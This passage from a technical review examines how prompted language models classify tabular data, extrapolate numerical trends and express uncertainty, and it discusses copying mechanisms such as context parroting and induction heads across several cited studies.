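More evidence comes from classification, where the model predicts a category instead of a number. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 without tools, code or fine-tuning.

The authors have a commercial connection to the subject. Garnelo works at Fundamental, which sells NEXUS, a model for tabular data, and the company hosts a white paper on such models by both authors. In its launch press release, Fundamental (2026) calls language models "poorly suited" to tabular data, and the paper recommends purpose-built tabular models, with NEXUS as its example.

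Garnelo and Czarnecki's two-dimensional test used 20 patterns, including spirals, checkerboards, concentric rings and simple blobs. For each pattern, Claude saw 60 labelled points and then labelled a grid of 400 positions covering the rectangle around those points. They repeated this with the grid positions in ten different orders, took the most common label at each position, and looked for the closest match among 252 versions of conventional classifiers.

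A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel matched Claude's predictions best, agreeing on 91.6% of grid positions. Copying the label of the nearest example gave the same prediction as Claude on 91.0%. Most of the disagreements with the Gaussian process were near the boundaries between classes. Predictions from Qwen3-235B, an open model, also matched distance-based methods best, though different ones.

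The gap between 91.6% and 91.0% is about 48 of 8,000 positions, too small to show which method Claude resembles more. Any two sensible classifiers will also agree across most of a region where all nearby points share a label.

Older models produced more irregular boundaries. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports them even when a straight line could separate the classes, regardless of the model's size or the number of examples. Newer models may produce smoother boundaries because they are better at the task, but taking the most common of ten answers also removes some of the irregularity.

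Theory gives some reason to expect this kind of behaviour. Transformers, the networks behind these language models, combine information from different parts of the text using an operation called attention. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes standard attention as a form of kernel regression, a weighted average in which more similar items get more weight. It also cites a proof by Han and colleagues that in-context predictions approach kernel regression as the number of examples grows. But a language model stacks many layers of attention with other operations between them, so its final answer doesn't have to be an average of the example outputs.

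### Why accuracy falls on wider tables

On tables with more columns, Claude did much worse than conventional methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible reasons, mostly on 11 datasets with 4 to 60 columns. The prompt asked Claude to analyse the data before giving its predictions, so it could reason in writing. Their score is 0 for always guessing the most common class and 1 for matching the best conventional method on the original data.

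| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away until the two separate | Claude improved far less than logistic regression and got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy |
| Text hides the columns | Include the correct answer as one of the columns | Near-perfect at most widths, including 60 columns |
| The numbers are too long | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | No effect |
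| Too many rows to label at once | Ask for all the test rows, half or a quarter | Scores of 0.422, 0.412 and 0.407 |
| Too many columns | Mix the columns into a smaller or larger number of new ones | Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per column; the eight conventional methods stayed flat or improved |

Only the number of columns made a clear difference. In that test, each new column was a random weighted sum of the original ones. With about 16 or more such columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class.

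Mixing columns also removes any single column that is informative by itself, which could have hurt Claude regardless of width. In a second version of the test, Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded the 20 two-dimensional patterns to between 4 and 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. In general, any two of these columns are enough to recover the point, so Claude could have ignored the others, but its accuracy still fell quickly as columns were added. The fine-tuned models in LIFT also did no better than guessing the mean with 50 inputs, but most conventional methods failed there too.

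The rounding result is at most weak evidence against Fundamental's own explanation. In VentureBeat's *Fundamental emerges from stealth with first major foundation model trained*, its chief executive, Jeremy Fraenkel, blames the way language models split a number such as 2.3 into three tokens. Long decimals are evidently not the problem, and Vacareanu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 remained strong on two Friedman functions when they kept five decimals instead of two. But even a number with one decimal, such as 2.3, may take three tokens, so rounding does not test the effect of splitting numbers.

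Before these tests, Garnelo and Czarnecki checked whether Claude had memorized the datasets during pretraining. They removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked for labels for those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt should never give the missing label, and the conventional methods never did. Claude gave it almost every time on two famous datasets, breast cancer and iris flowers, and often on two others, so they excluded all four. Memorization is a likely explanation, but the instructions mentioned classes 0 and 1, so Claude might instead have detected that the new rows were different and given them the unused label. In that case, the exclusions removed some genuine successes.

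### Looking for a match in higher dimensions

On the wider tables, none of the 252 conventional classifiers closely matched Claude's predictions. The 30 closest each agreed with Claude on between 64.0% and 64.8% of predictions.

Claude's accuracy probably explains this ceiling. In the test with different numbers of rows, it was 64.3% on the same 11 datasets. A perfect classifier would agree with Claude exactly as often as Claude is right, so a good classifier will probably agree with it about that often, however Claude makes its predictions.

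Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested whether Claude might be an ordinary classifier that increasingly defaults to the most common class as columns are added. They replaced a growing share of each classifier's predictions with that class, choosing the share that best matched Claude. This raised agreement with Claude by at most 0.64 percentage points.

The test is evidence against a gradual shift towards answering with the most common class, but it can't rule out random errors. In a two-class problem, a model that copies the nearest neighbour and then flips 35% of its answers at random would agree with the nearest-neighbour rule 65% of the time, and adding noise to the rule would only lower this agreement. Claude could therefore still be comparing distances on wide tables, but making many mistakes.

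### Stated rules and actual predictions

Asking the model how it made its predictions doesn't reliably reveal its method. In a separate test on the 20 patterns, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 160 labelled points and asked for 40 predictions, an explanation and a formula for the rule. The predictions and the explanation both fitted the true pattern in 6 cases, and neither did in 10. In the other 4, the predictions were largely right but the explanation was wrong, so Claude evidently had a better method than the one it described.

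Vacareanu and colleagues saw the same thing with numbers. On the line with waves, Claude 3 Opus explained that it would fit a straight line, gave the wrong coefficients and arrived at 40.69, while the correct output was 30.86. When they told it to give only its best estimate, it answered 30.91. On a Friedman function, it wrote out a formula that equals about 3,616 but gave the result as 436.60, close to the correct 434.54, so the written calculation can't have produced that answer.

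### How the two studies fit together

Akata and colleagues found errors well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule and no loss of accuracy with up to four inputs. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude was almost equivalent to that rule in two dimensions and failed as columns were added. The two studies used different models, but their results would be compatible even if the models had been the same.

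One reason is noise. When the noise is as large as the signal, averaging several neighbours predicts much better than copying one. The patterns in the plane had little noise, so both approaches usually gave the same answer.

Classification can also miss differences between methods that would show up in regression. If one method puts the probability of class A at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.6, both answer "A" and are counted as agreeing. In regression, 0.9 and 0.6 are different predictions with different errors. A model that smooths over nearby examples could therefore beat the nearest-neighbour rule in the regression study and only match it in the classification study.

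The two studies also cover different numbers of columns. If Claude's score fell evenly by 0.009 per column, it would drop by only about 0.03 between one column and four, which would be easy to miss. The failure was clearest at about 16 columns and above, four times the maximum in the regression study. The best evidence that models can handle four inputs comes from the noise-free Friedman functions, where there was plenty to learn from the examples. On one of these functions, which has four inputs, Claude 3 Opus outperformed every conventional method except linear regression with polynomial terms.

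Local smoothing therefore describes prompted models fairly well when the function has few inputs and no simple formula. When the function is linear, the strongest models come close to linear regression, whereas no method that averaged neighbouring examples did.

These results don't show what happens in a wide gap. With 49 random examples between 0 and 29, the largest gap between neighbours is about 2.6 on average, or 9% of the interval, whereas the gap in LIFT covered 30%. Neither study tests extrapolation, because the regression queries came from the same interval as the examples and the grid stopped at the edges of the rectangle around the labelled points. A method that averages nearby outputs and a method that has found the underlying rule can give almost the same answers in these regions and very different answers outside them.

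## Prompted models: predictions beyond the examples

Prompted models can continue a trend beyond their examples, at least when the trend is simple or named in the prompt. It is less clear how often they do so without being told the type of function. Most of the experiments could not have distinguished a model that found the trend from one that copied earlier values or gave a default answer.

### Continuing a sequence

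Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, gave several early models the first few periods of a wave and had them continue it. The prompt listed the outputs in order, as whole numbers from 0 to 100, with no inputs and no description of the function. Each number's position in the list therefore serves as x, and everything the model writes is extrapolation. The models answered directly, one number after another.

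The study used three kinds of wave, and they differ in how much they can show.

| Wave | Correct continuation | Result of copying the last period |
|---|---|---|
| a·sin(bx) | Repeats earlier values | Correct |
| ax·sin(bx) | Peaks higher and troughs lower than any example | Swings too small |
| (a/2ˣ)·sin(bx) | Swings shrink, so values stay in range | Swings too large |

Several models continued the constant wave almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of extrapolation, because context parroting (finding a similar earlier stretch and copying what followed it) would do equally well.

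The growing wave is a better test, since a model that stayed within the range of its examples would cut off every new peak. Larger models and longer contexts again gave better predictions, and the plots include completions by text-davinci-003, a large GPT-3 model. The published score is an average distance between the predicted and true curves after stretching them in time to align them as well as possible, so it doesn't show how many predictions exceeded the highest example. The whole wave also had to fit between 0 and 100, so the models never had to write an unusual number.

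Two of the study's robot tasks also required values beyond the examples. In one, the prompt contained two loops of a drawing that drifted steadily across a whiteboard, and the model had to add a third. Text-davinci-003 did this well. In the other, the prompt contained paths that carried a marker 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way to a cup, each labelled with a reward, and the model had to produce a path with a higher reward. It managed this to some extent, but only when the examples followed a clear progression, which shuffling them would destroy. Listing (x, y) pairs in random order similarly obscures a trend.

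### Copying a step instead of a value

Recent tests with an unnamed function are rare. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed one in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. Each sequence contains whole numbers between 0 and 999, and no number appears twice, so repeating an earlier value is always wrong. The steps between neighbouring numbers follow no pattern at first, and then the same steps recur from a different starting number. If 411, 417, 409 appeared earlier and the sequence now ends in 444, 450, the next number is 442, because a step of −8 followed the step of +6 last time.

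Llama 3.1-8B was given 29 numbers and predicted the thirtieth directly. Over 10,000 sequences, its mean absolute error was 4.27 and its R² was 0.9958, which the authors call strong performance. However, a rule that always repeated the latest number would have an error of about 5, barely worse than the model's, because the steps range from −9 to 9, excluding 0, and their average size is about 5. If the correct answers were spread evenly from 0 to 999, this rule would even have a higher R², about 0.9996, because R² compares the errors with the very large spread of the answers.

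The study's stronger evidence comes from the model's internal activity. Chowdhury and colleagues took 100 sequences that the model had completed correctly and copied parts of its internal activity from each into a run on a list that contained only the number 100. The model then gave more probability to 100 plus the step from the original sequence. So at least in these cases, it had retrieved a step and added it to the latest number, producing a value that wasn't in the prompt.

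This design separates repeating a value from continuing a pattern, but it hardly tests whether a model will predict values outside the range of its examples. The sequences rise and fall, so the next number usually lies between the lowest and highest so far. *TabularMath*, discussed earlier, did test this, and GPT-OSS-120B got many of the answers right, but the model could reason in writing before answering.

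### Two points and a named function

Lei and Cooper tested much more distant inputs. They told a model that a function was linear, gave it two points with x between −5 and 5, and asked for the output at 40 inputs from 10 to 10,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each query had its own prompt, and the model answered directly. On three randomly chosen lines, the predictions stayed broadly consistent with the true function.

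Their evidence is a set of plots, which is enough to rule out that the predictions stayed within the range of the examples. On a line with slope 0.9, a model that stayed in range would be about 9,000 too low at x = 10,000. Smaller errors are harder to see, and some are unavoidable because the prompts typically rounded numbers to two decimals. If the two points are one unit apart, rounding the outputs can change the slope by up to 0.01, and therefore the prediction at x = 10,000 by up to 100.

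Lei and Cooper ran the same test with three Gaussian functions, which are bell-shaped curves that fall towards zero on both sides. The model correctly predicted values near zero at large inputs. Since a Gaussian is always positive, these predictions will usually have been below the range of the two example outputs. The model could also have defaulted to zero because the input was strange, but the linear results make this unlikely.

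However, two points and the word "linear" determine the whole function, so the test shows that the model can apply a rule it is given. The LIFT models, which did not continue a quadratic trend, had 200 points but no hint about the type of function.

Lei and Cooper also cite this experiment as evidence that a model's default trends persist at large inputs. But the prompt named the function family, so the results don't show how the model would extrapolate by default. Lei and Cooper found the default trends in a separate test, by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini no examples. The predictions still formed patterns, such as straight or steadily rising lines, which must have come from pretraining or the prompt's wording.

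When the function family isn't named, a model that prefers straight lines could continue a linear trend without having learned much from the examples. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) gives a hint of such a preference. When a language model generated function-learning problems for the study, about 75% of the functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic.

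### How the wording and the query format change the curve

In their main experiments, Lei and Cooper kept the examples fixed and changed only the prompt's description of the function. Some prompts described its type as unknown, or only as nonlinear. Others gave the correct family and general formula, sometimes with a hint about the shape or the exact parameters. One named the wrong family.

To see which family of functions the predictions resembled, they fitted a line, a parabola, a Gaussian and a sine wave to each set of predictions and picked the best fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Across models and four families, naming the right family made the predictions more accurate and more likely to have the right shape. Adding more correct detail helped further. Naming the wrong family made the predictions worse on both measures, even though the examples were the same. The word "nonlinear"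 had little effect.

The queries in these experiments ran from −5 to 5, so they tested extrapolation only where the few examples didn't reach the ends of that interval. But the result matters for any extrapolation test, because if a single word in the prompt can change the shape of the predicted curve, a flat prediction under one wording doesn't show that the prediction would be flat under another.

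The query format also matters. Lei and Cooper gave six models two points, told them that the function was Gaussian or logistic (an S-shaped curve), and collected 50 answers at a temperature of 1. When each query had its own prompt, the predictions mostly fit the two points and, surprisingly, still formed smooth curves. When the models answered all the queries in one list, each curve was more coherent but the predictions fit the two points less often.

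They counted a prediction as compatible if some function in the named family passes through it and both examples. Suppose the examples are (0, 1) and (1, 0.5) and the family is Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola that bends downwards, so every Gaussian through these points is below 0.25 at x = 2. Any prediction from 0.5 to 1, including a repeat of either example's output, therefore fails there. At x = −1, however, every positive value below 2 passes, including everything from 0.5 to 1. The published rates pool all the queries, so they don't show how the models did beyond the examples.

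Lei and Cooper noticed two other patterns in the models' predictions for Gaussians. Predictions rarely rose above about 1, and the models often treated the two examples as lying on opposite sides of the peak, even though both could lie on the same slope. A model that places the peak between the examples would predict that the curve falls on both sides of them, so it would tend to miss cases where the curve keeps rising beyond the examples.

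These models can predict values far above 1 for linear functions, so the ceiling near 1 is not a general limit on the numbers they can write. It plausibly comes from the textbook formula exp(−x²/2), which peaks at exactly 1. In that case, the number comes from pretraining, and when both examples are below 1, predicting it would neither repeat an example nor stay within their range. Multiplying all the outputs by 10 would test this. If the ceiling moved to 10, it would depend on the examples, but if it stayed near 1, it would contradict any example above it.

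### Forecasts that run away

Lei and Cooper's models gave mostly sensible curves, whether or not they were biased. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, Biggs and Willis (2026) found that long lists of predictions can go badly wrong.

Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model, received a short description of a function and some examples. It reasoned in writing, for up to roughly 500 words, before giving any numbers. In one test the description was "A periodic function with a linear trend". The 20 examples covered x from −2 to 0, and the model had to predict the function up to x = 2.

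They compared two ways of getting predictions from the language model, scoring each input separately and having the model write the whole list. They also trained a small neural network on random smooth and periodic curves, without any text, and combined it with the language model's separate predictions. The table gives mean absolute errors for this function and for carbon dioxide levels at the Mauna Loa observatory.

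| Method | Periodic with trend | Mauna Loa |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, separate predictions | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Language model, whole list | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| Small network alone | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| Network and language model combined | 0.26 | 0.80 |

On the periodic function, the language model's separate predictions followed the upward trend but were very widely spread. The small network had never trained on linear trends, and its predictions drifted back towards its default. Its average error was still slightly lower than the language model's, so average error is a poor way to tell whether a model continued the trend or ignored it.

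The prompts helped the models somewhat by stating the allowed range of outputs. For the periodic function, this was −3.5 to 3.5, while the example outputs ran from −1.69 to 1.16. Biggs and Willis scored separate predictions only within the allowed range, so these could not fall outside it. For the Mauna Loa data, the prompt allowed 405 to 430 parts per million, while the highest example was 419.0, which suggested that higher values were possible. The prompt also named the observatory and the dates, and the measurements are public, so they may have been in the model's pretraining data.

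The whole-list method failed differently from LIFT. When Biggs and Willis asked for 32 predictions of the periodic function, the lists did not diverge. At 96, some diverged, and at 256 most did. The divergent lists often settled into a straight line, even where it disagreed with the examples. Some reflected only the first few examples. Biggs and Willis suspect that errors earlier in a list distort the model's later predictions.

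A prediction outside the range of the examples doesn't necessarily show that the model has found the trend. Predictions that continue in a straight line regardless of the trend also leave that range, and they might look successful when the function is linear.

### When copying is a good prediction

The clearest recent report of copying is *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies solar array wings that engineers shake before launch. In a gentle test at 0.5 g, the engineers measure how strongly each point on the wing responds at different frequencies. They need to predict the response to shaking 16 times as strong, at 8 g.

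Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus the curve from the gentle test as 48 numbers, each the logarithm of the ratio of response to input. The models answered directly with 48 numbers for the 8 g test. A second version of the prompt also contained the four pairs of curves from the other wing whose gentle-test curves were most similar to the given one.

The table gives root-mean-square errors in log₁₀ units for the two wings, called +Y and −Y. An error of 0.104 corresponds to about 27%. The last two columns cover only the frequencies where the true response was above 20 g, which matter most to the engineers.

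| Method | −Y wing | +Y wing | −Y, strong responses | +Y, strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no examples | 0.104 | 0.187 | 0.204 | 0.230 |
| DeepSeek, four examples | 0.109 | 0.216 | 0.256 | 0.312 |
| Qwen-plus, no examples | 0.106 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.225 |
| Qwen-plus, four examples | 0.270 | 0.314 | 0.623 | 0.431 |
| Change taken from the same four examples, no language model | 0.116 | 0.205 | 0.228 | 0.271 |
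| Linear extrapolation | 0.102 | 0.186 | 0.209 | 0.233 |
| Small neural network built for the task | 0.085 | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.197 |

Wu and colleagues report that, without examples, both models essentially copied the gentle-test curve. The models' errors did not differ significantly from those of linear extrapolation. The purpose-built network was significantly better overall on both wings.

Linear extrapolation here means predicting the 0.5 g curve again at 8 g. In a linear structure, doubling the input doubles the response, so the ratio of response to input is the same at every level. Copying the 0.5 g curve and extrapolating linearly therefore give identical answers, and no error score could distinguish them.

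Copying scores well because the true change is small. Between the two levels, the typical resonance (a frequency at which the wing shakes especially strongly) moved down by 1.5%, and its peak fell by about 5%, which is only 0.02 in log₁₀ units. The 48 frequencies in the prompt are about 6.6% apart, so the typical shift is less than a quarter of the gap between neighbours. Copying causes larger errors mainly on the steep sides of a peak. Where the response rises tenfold over a 10% change in frequency, a 1.5% shift changes the value by about 0.15 log₁₀ units.

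Without examples, the prompt also contained no trend to continue, because it included only one curve at one level and didn't show how the response changes as the shaking gets stronger. The four examples did show this change, but they made the task closer to interpolation, because they covered the 8 g level and came from similar points.

The examples made both models less accurate. For Qwen-plus, most of the increase in error came from two channels on each wing, where its predictions were off by more than a factor of ten. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) similarly reports that its model forecast a series less accurately when the prompt included two example stretches of 720 values each. Without the examples, the model's explanations mostly cited the latest values, but such explanations are weak evidence of how a model makes predictions.

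An exact copy would have had the same error as linear extrapolation. The models' errors differed slightly, so they changed at least some of the numbers, but overall the changes didn't help. Counting how many of the 48 values matched the prompt exactly would show how much the models copied.

### Uncertainty beyond the examples

If a model can't tell how a function continues, its answers should at least become less certain. Lei and Cooper developed a measure of whether a model is uncertain in the right places. For each query, they follow these steps:

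1. Draw many functions at random from a known family, such as Gaussians.
2. Keep those that pass through the examples, within a small tolerance.
3. Calculate the variance of the remaining functions' values at the query. This is high where functions that fit the examples disagree.

They then compare this variance with the model's own uncertainty, measured as either the average improbability of the tokens in its answer or the variance of repeated answers. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the two across all queries. It is 1 if the model's uncertainty always increases with the disagreement among the functions, and negative if it tends to decrease.

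With ordinary prompts, alignment was often weak or negative. When each query had its own prompt, adding a warning that many functions could still fit the points improved alignment. The warning helped much less when the model answered all the queries in one list. An unrelated warning about the colour, texture and smell of food barely changed the predictions made in separate prompts.

In Lei and Cooper's tests on Gaussian and logistic functions, a low alignment score doesn't mean that a model is too confident far from its examples. All the Gaussians that fit the examples are close to zero far from them, so a well-aligned model should be fairly certain there and most uncertain near the possible peak. A model whose uncertainty simply grew with distance would score poorly. The score also depends only on ranks, so a model could score a perfect 1 with uncertainties a hundred times too small.

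In another experiment, which comes closer to the question, they revealed 20 points one at a time and, after each, asked for predictions at 41 inputs from −5 to 5. When the least informative points came first, the early examples tended to be redundant or to cover only part of the interval. The language model's confidence stayed high for longer with this ordering, although many of the queries were probably well outside the range of the examples given so far. When the most informative points came first, its confidence dropped earlier and then recovered.

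By contrast, a Gaussian process became less uncertain as points arrived, and it ended in the same state regardless of their order. An ideal learner with a fixed set of candidate functions should behave this way, because each new point can only rule functions out. Even after the language model had seen all 20 points, its predictions and confidence could still depend on their order. When Lei and Cooper inserted a false point near the end, accuracy dropped abruptly and recovered less than when the false point came earlier, because few correct points followed.

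Biggs and Willis found broad uncertainty beyond the examples when they scored each prediction separately. In a test with two or three months of San Diego rainfall, these predictions spread widely after the first year. The whole-list answers were nearly identical and followed a fixed seasonal pattern that hardly changed with a third month of data. On the periodic function, the true curve lay outside the spread of the whole-list answers. Both methods used the same model and the same kind of written reasoning, so agreement between repeated lists is a poor guide to whether an extrapolation is right.

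### What a decisive test would vary

A test of extrapolation first needs functions whose correct outputs fall outside the range of the example outputs. It also needs several kinds of trend, because a model that defaults to straight lines would pass a linear test. A quadratic, an exponential and a curve that levels off would expose this default, and a model that continues every rise would also fail on the curve that levels off. There should be enough examples to make one simple rule much more plausible than the alternatives.

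The score should also allow for partial continuation, because a pass-or-fail test would lump different behaviours together. Examples come from models built for forecasting, which are not language models. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that the predictions of TabPFN-TS stay within or close to the range of the observed outputs. In *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), forecasting models continued trends but predicted weaker ones. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) found that three forecasting models reacted too weakly to exponential growth.

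One suitable score is the share of the remaining change that the model predicts:

c = (ŷ − y_edge) / (y_true − y_edge)

Here ŷ is the prediction, y_true the correct output and y_edge the output of the outermost example on that side. For y = 0.9x with examples up to x = 10, the possible results at x = 15 include these:

| Prediction | c | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | Returns to a default |
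| 9 | 0 | Repeats the last output |
| 11.25 | 0.5 | Continues the trend at half strength |
| 13.5 | 1 | Continues the trend correctly |
| 18 | 2 | Overshoots |

This score can't detect repeated values, so it should be reported with a count of exact matches. The outputs should have enough decimal places to make chance matches rare.

The same examples should then appear under different conditions. The prompt could leave the function unnamed, name it correctly or name it wrongly, without ever stating the allowed range. The examples could be in order of x or shuffled. Each prompt could contain one query or a list of them, and the model could answer directly or reason first. The queries should range from just outside the examples to thousands of times their span away, since a model might follow a trend for a short distance and then level off. Multiplying the example outputs by an unusual factor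 would reveal ceilings that come from familiar numbers.

Such a test would be cheap. Testing six functions at five distances, with three wordings, two query formats and 50 repeated answers, would take 9,000 predictions per model. Wu and colleagues paid about $0.15 for roughly 350 requests, most of them much longer than the ones in this test would be.

The repeated answers should stay separate in the analysis, because averaging can hide values that recur. An even mix of 9 and 13.5 would average 11.25 and look as if the model had continued the trend at half the slope. The individual answers would also show whether the spread is wider at x = 15 than at x = 5, where the examples leave little doubt about the answer.

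## Two explanations: copying from the context and writing numbers as tokens

One common explanation for why a language model might repeat its example outputs, or stay close to them, is that it copies from its context. Another is that it learns and writes numbers as strings of tokens, with a training objective that ignores how far apart two numbers are.

### How a transformer copies

Each layer of a transformer contains several components called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the current position.

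An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns: after A B ... A, it predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how this works across two layers. Take the sequence 7 4 2 9 7:

1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The position of the 4 now also contains the information "preceded by 7".
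2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final 7 has a query that matches "preceded by 7". The best match is the position of the 4.
3. The head copies the 4 to the final position, which makes 4 the most likely next token.

Both layers are necessary. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that a single head calculates each attention score only from the two positions it is comparing. Without the first step, nothing at the position of the 4 links it to the 7.

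Experiments show that language models rely on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their accuracy at predicting made-up token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, although they still retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences.

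When a table of x and y values ends in a new query such as "x = 15, y =", the full query has no earlier match. Only "y =" appeared before, and it appeared in every row. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) finds that small trained transformers handle such cases by blending the tokens that followed exact and partial matches. Some also give a little probability to tokens that never followed the pattern being matched.

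Blended copying can combine parts of different example outputs. If the model copies one digit at a time, it could take an 8 from one row of the table for y = 0.9x and a 4 from another and write 8.40, which is in range but isn't in the table. The model may therefore be copying even when its answers don't repeat any of the example outputs.

### Context parroting on a rising series

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turn copying into a complete forecasting method. It takes a series of L values and a pattern length D, and works as follows:

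1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Compare them with every stretch of D values in the series, leaving out the last D values, and calculate the Euclidean distance to each.
3. Choose the closest stretch.
4. Copy everything that came after it, and repeat the copied values until the forecast is long enough.

For example, the outputs of y = 0.9x for x from 3 to 10 are 2.7, 3.6, 4.5, 5.4, 6.3, 7.2, 8.1 and 9.0. With D = 2, the method finds the earlier pair closest to the last two values, 8.1 and 9.0. That pair is 6.3 and 7.2, at a distance of about 2.55. The values after it are 8.1 and 9.0, so the method copies them repeatedly.

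| x | Correct output | Parroted output |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 13 | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| 14 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 8.1 |

The method can't output a value that isn't in the context, because its fourth step only copies values from there. A different D or a longer series wouldn't change this.

Zhang and Gilpin also describe a softer version of parroting, which averages the values that followed several matches and gives closer matches more weight. With one choice of weights, this is a simplified form of attention. Strict parroting only repeats values from the context, whereas the average can be a new number, though it can't fall outside the range of those values.

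A model that copies steps instead of values doesn't have this limit. On the rising series every step is 0.9, so the model would correctly predict 9.9, 10.8 and so on. On y = x² for the same inputs, it would alternate between the last two steps, 17 and 19, and reach 189 at x = 15. That is well above the largest example output, 100, but below the correct answer, 225.

### Forecasting chaotic systems

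Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on 135 chaotic systems, which follow fixed equations but are hard to predict because small differences grow exponentially. They measured time in units of the Lyapunov time, which is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the main comparison, each method saw 512 values of one variable and predicted the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. They repeated this from 20 random starting points for each system.

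They compared parroting with six pretrained forecasting models: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix. They measured mean absolute error, mean squared error and a symmetric percentage error,

sMAPE = (200 / T) × Σ |xₜ − x̂ₜ| / (|xₜ| + |x̂ₜ|)

where xₜ is the true value, x̂ₜ the prediction and T the number of predictions. Because no method can follow a chaotic system for long, they also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the overall distribution of predicted states with the true one.

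Parroting had a lower percentage error and a lower KL divergence than all six models. The table shows a related comparison with four of the models, on series rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | How long forecasts stayed accurate (Lyapunov times) | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.173 |
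| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.346 |

Chronos came closest, and Zhang and Gilpin found that it often copies from its context. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt instead underestimated the swings, and their forecasts often drifted quickly to the mean of the series. Such forecasts stay within the range of the earlier values but don't repeat them.

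Parroting had less of an advantage on other data. It had the lowest mean absolute error on heart recordings and electronic circuits, and tied with Moirai on a set of coupled oscillators. Moirai and Time-MoE did slightly better than parroting on a turbulent flow.

A chaotic system of this kind stays within a bounded region and keeps returning close to earlier states, so the correct value is nearly always in range and copying is a sensible strategy. We can therefore learn little from these results about extrapolation in the sense used here. Parroting does poorly when a series has a trend, and Zhang and Gilpin leave extending it to such series for future work. Chronos beat parroting when the context was short, which they attribute partly to Chronos's ability to continue a local trend.

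The models in this experiment are also not language models. Chronos has a language model's architecture and treats ranges of values as tokens, but it was trained on time series instead of text. Zhang and Gilpin propose that parroting could come from several induction heads working together, and that this would explain why language models can forecast at all. They base this on the similarity between parroting and what induction heads do, and did not find such a circuit in a language model.

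There is some evidence from inside Chronos. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, looked at its attention while it forecast three waves:

- On a regular wave, attention was concentrated at the matching point in each earlier period, and the forecast was almost perfect.
- On a wave that grew and then shrank, Chronos matched the end of the series to its beginning and predicted growth when the wave should have kept shrinking.
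- On a wave that only shrank, there was no growing stretch to copy. Chronos attended to recent values and got the trend right.

So even a model that often copies can follow a trend when there is no misleading match in the context. However, a shrinking wave stays within the range of earlier values, so this example doesn't test whether Chronos would predict values higher than any it had seen.

### Circuits for numerical prompts

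Studies that trace how a model processes a numerical prompt provide the most direct evidence about copying. They show that attention heads can carry a rule, as well as a value, from the examples to the query.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models additions whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The expected answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models could not succeed by copying one. All six models they tested learned the pattern to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

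They then traced the extra +1 through Gemma-2 9B, using numbers from 0 to 9. The circuit resembles an induction head:

1. At each example answer, some heads attend to the equals sign before it and register the difference between the ordinary sum and the answer shown.
2. At the final equals sign, other heads attend to the example answers and retrieve this difference as a "+1".
3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with the ordinary sum.

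To test the second step, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these heads with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt with correct sums. With 16 examples, accuracy on the altered sums dropped from 86% to 0%, and the model returned to ordinary addition every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The heads also contributed different parts of the rule. For an input x, one raised the probability of x + 1, another lowered the probability of x − 1, and a third raised the probability of all digits greater than x.

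This finding goes beyond the recurring steps that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, because the model had to add the retrieved +1 to a sum it calculated itself. But the rule is very simple, and the correct answers usually lay within the range of the example answers.

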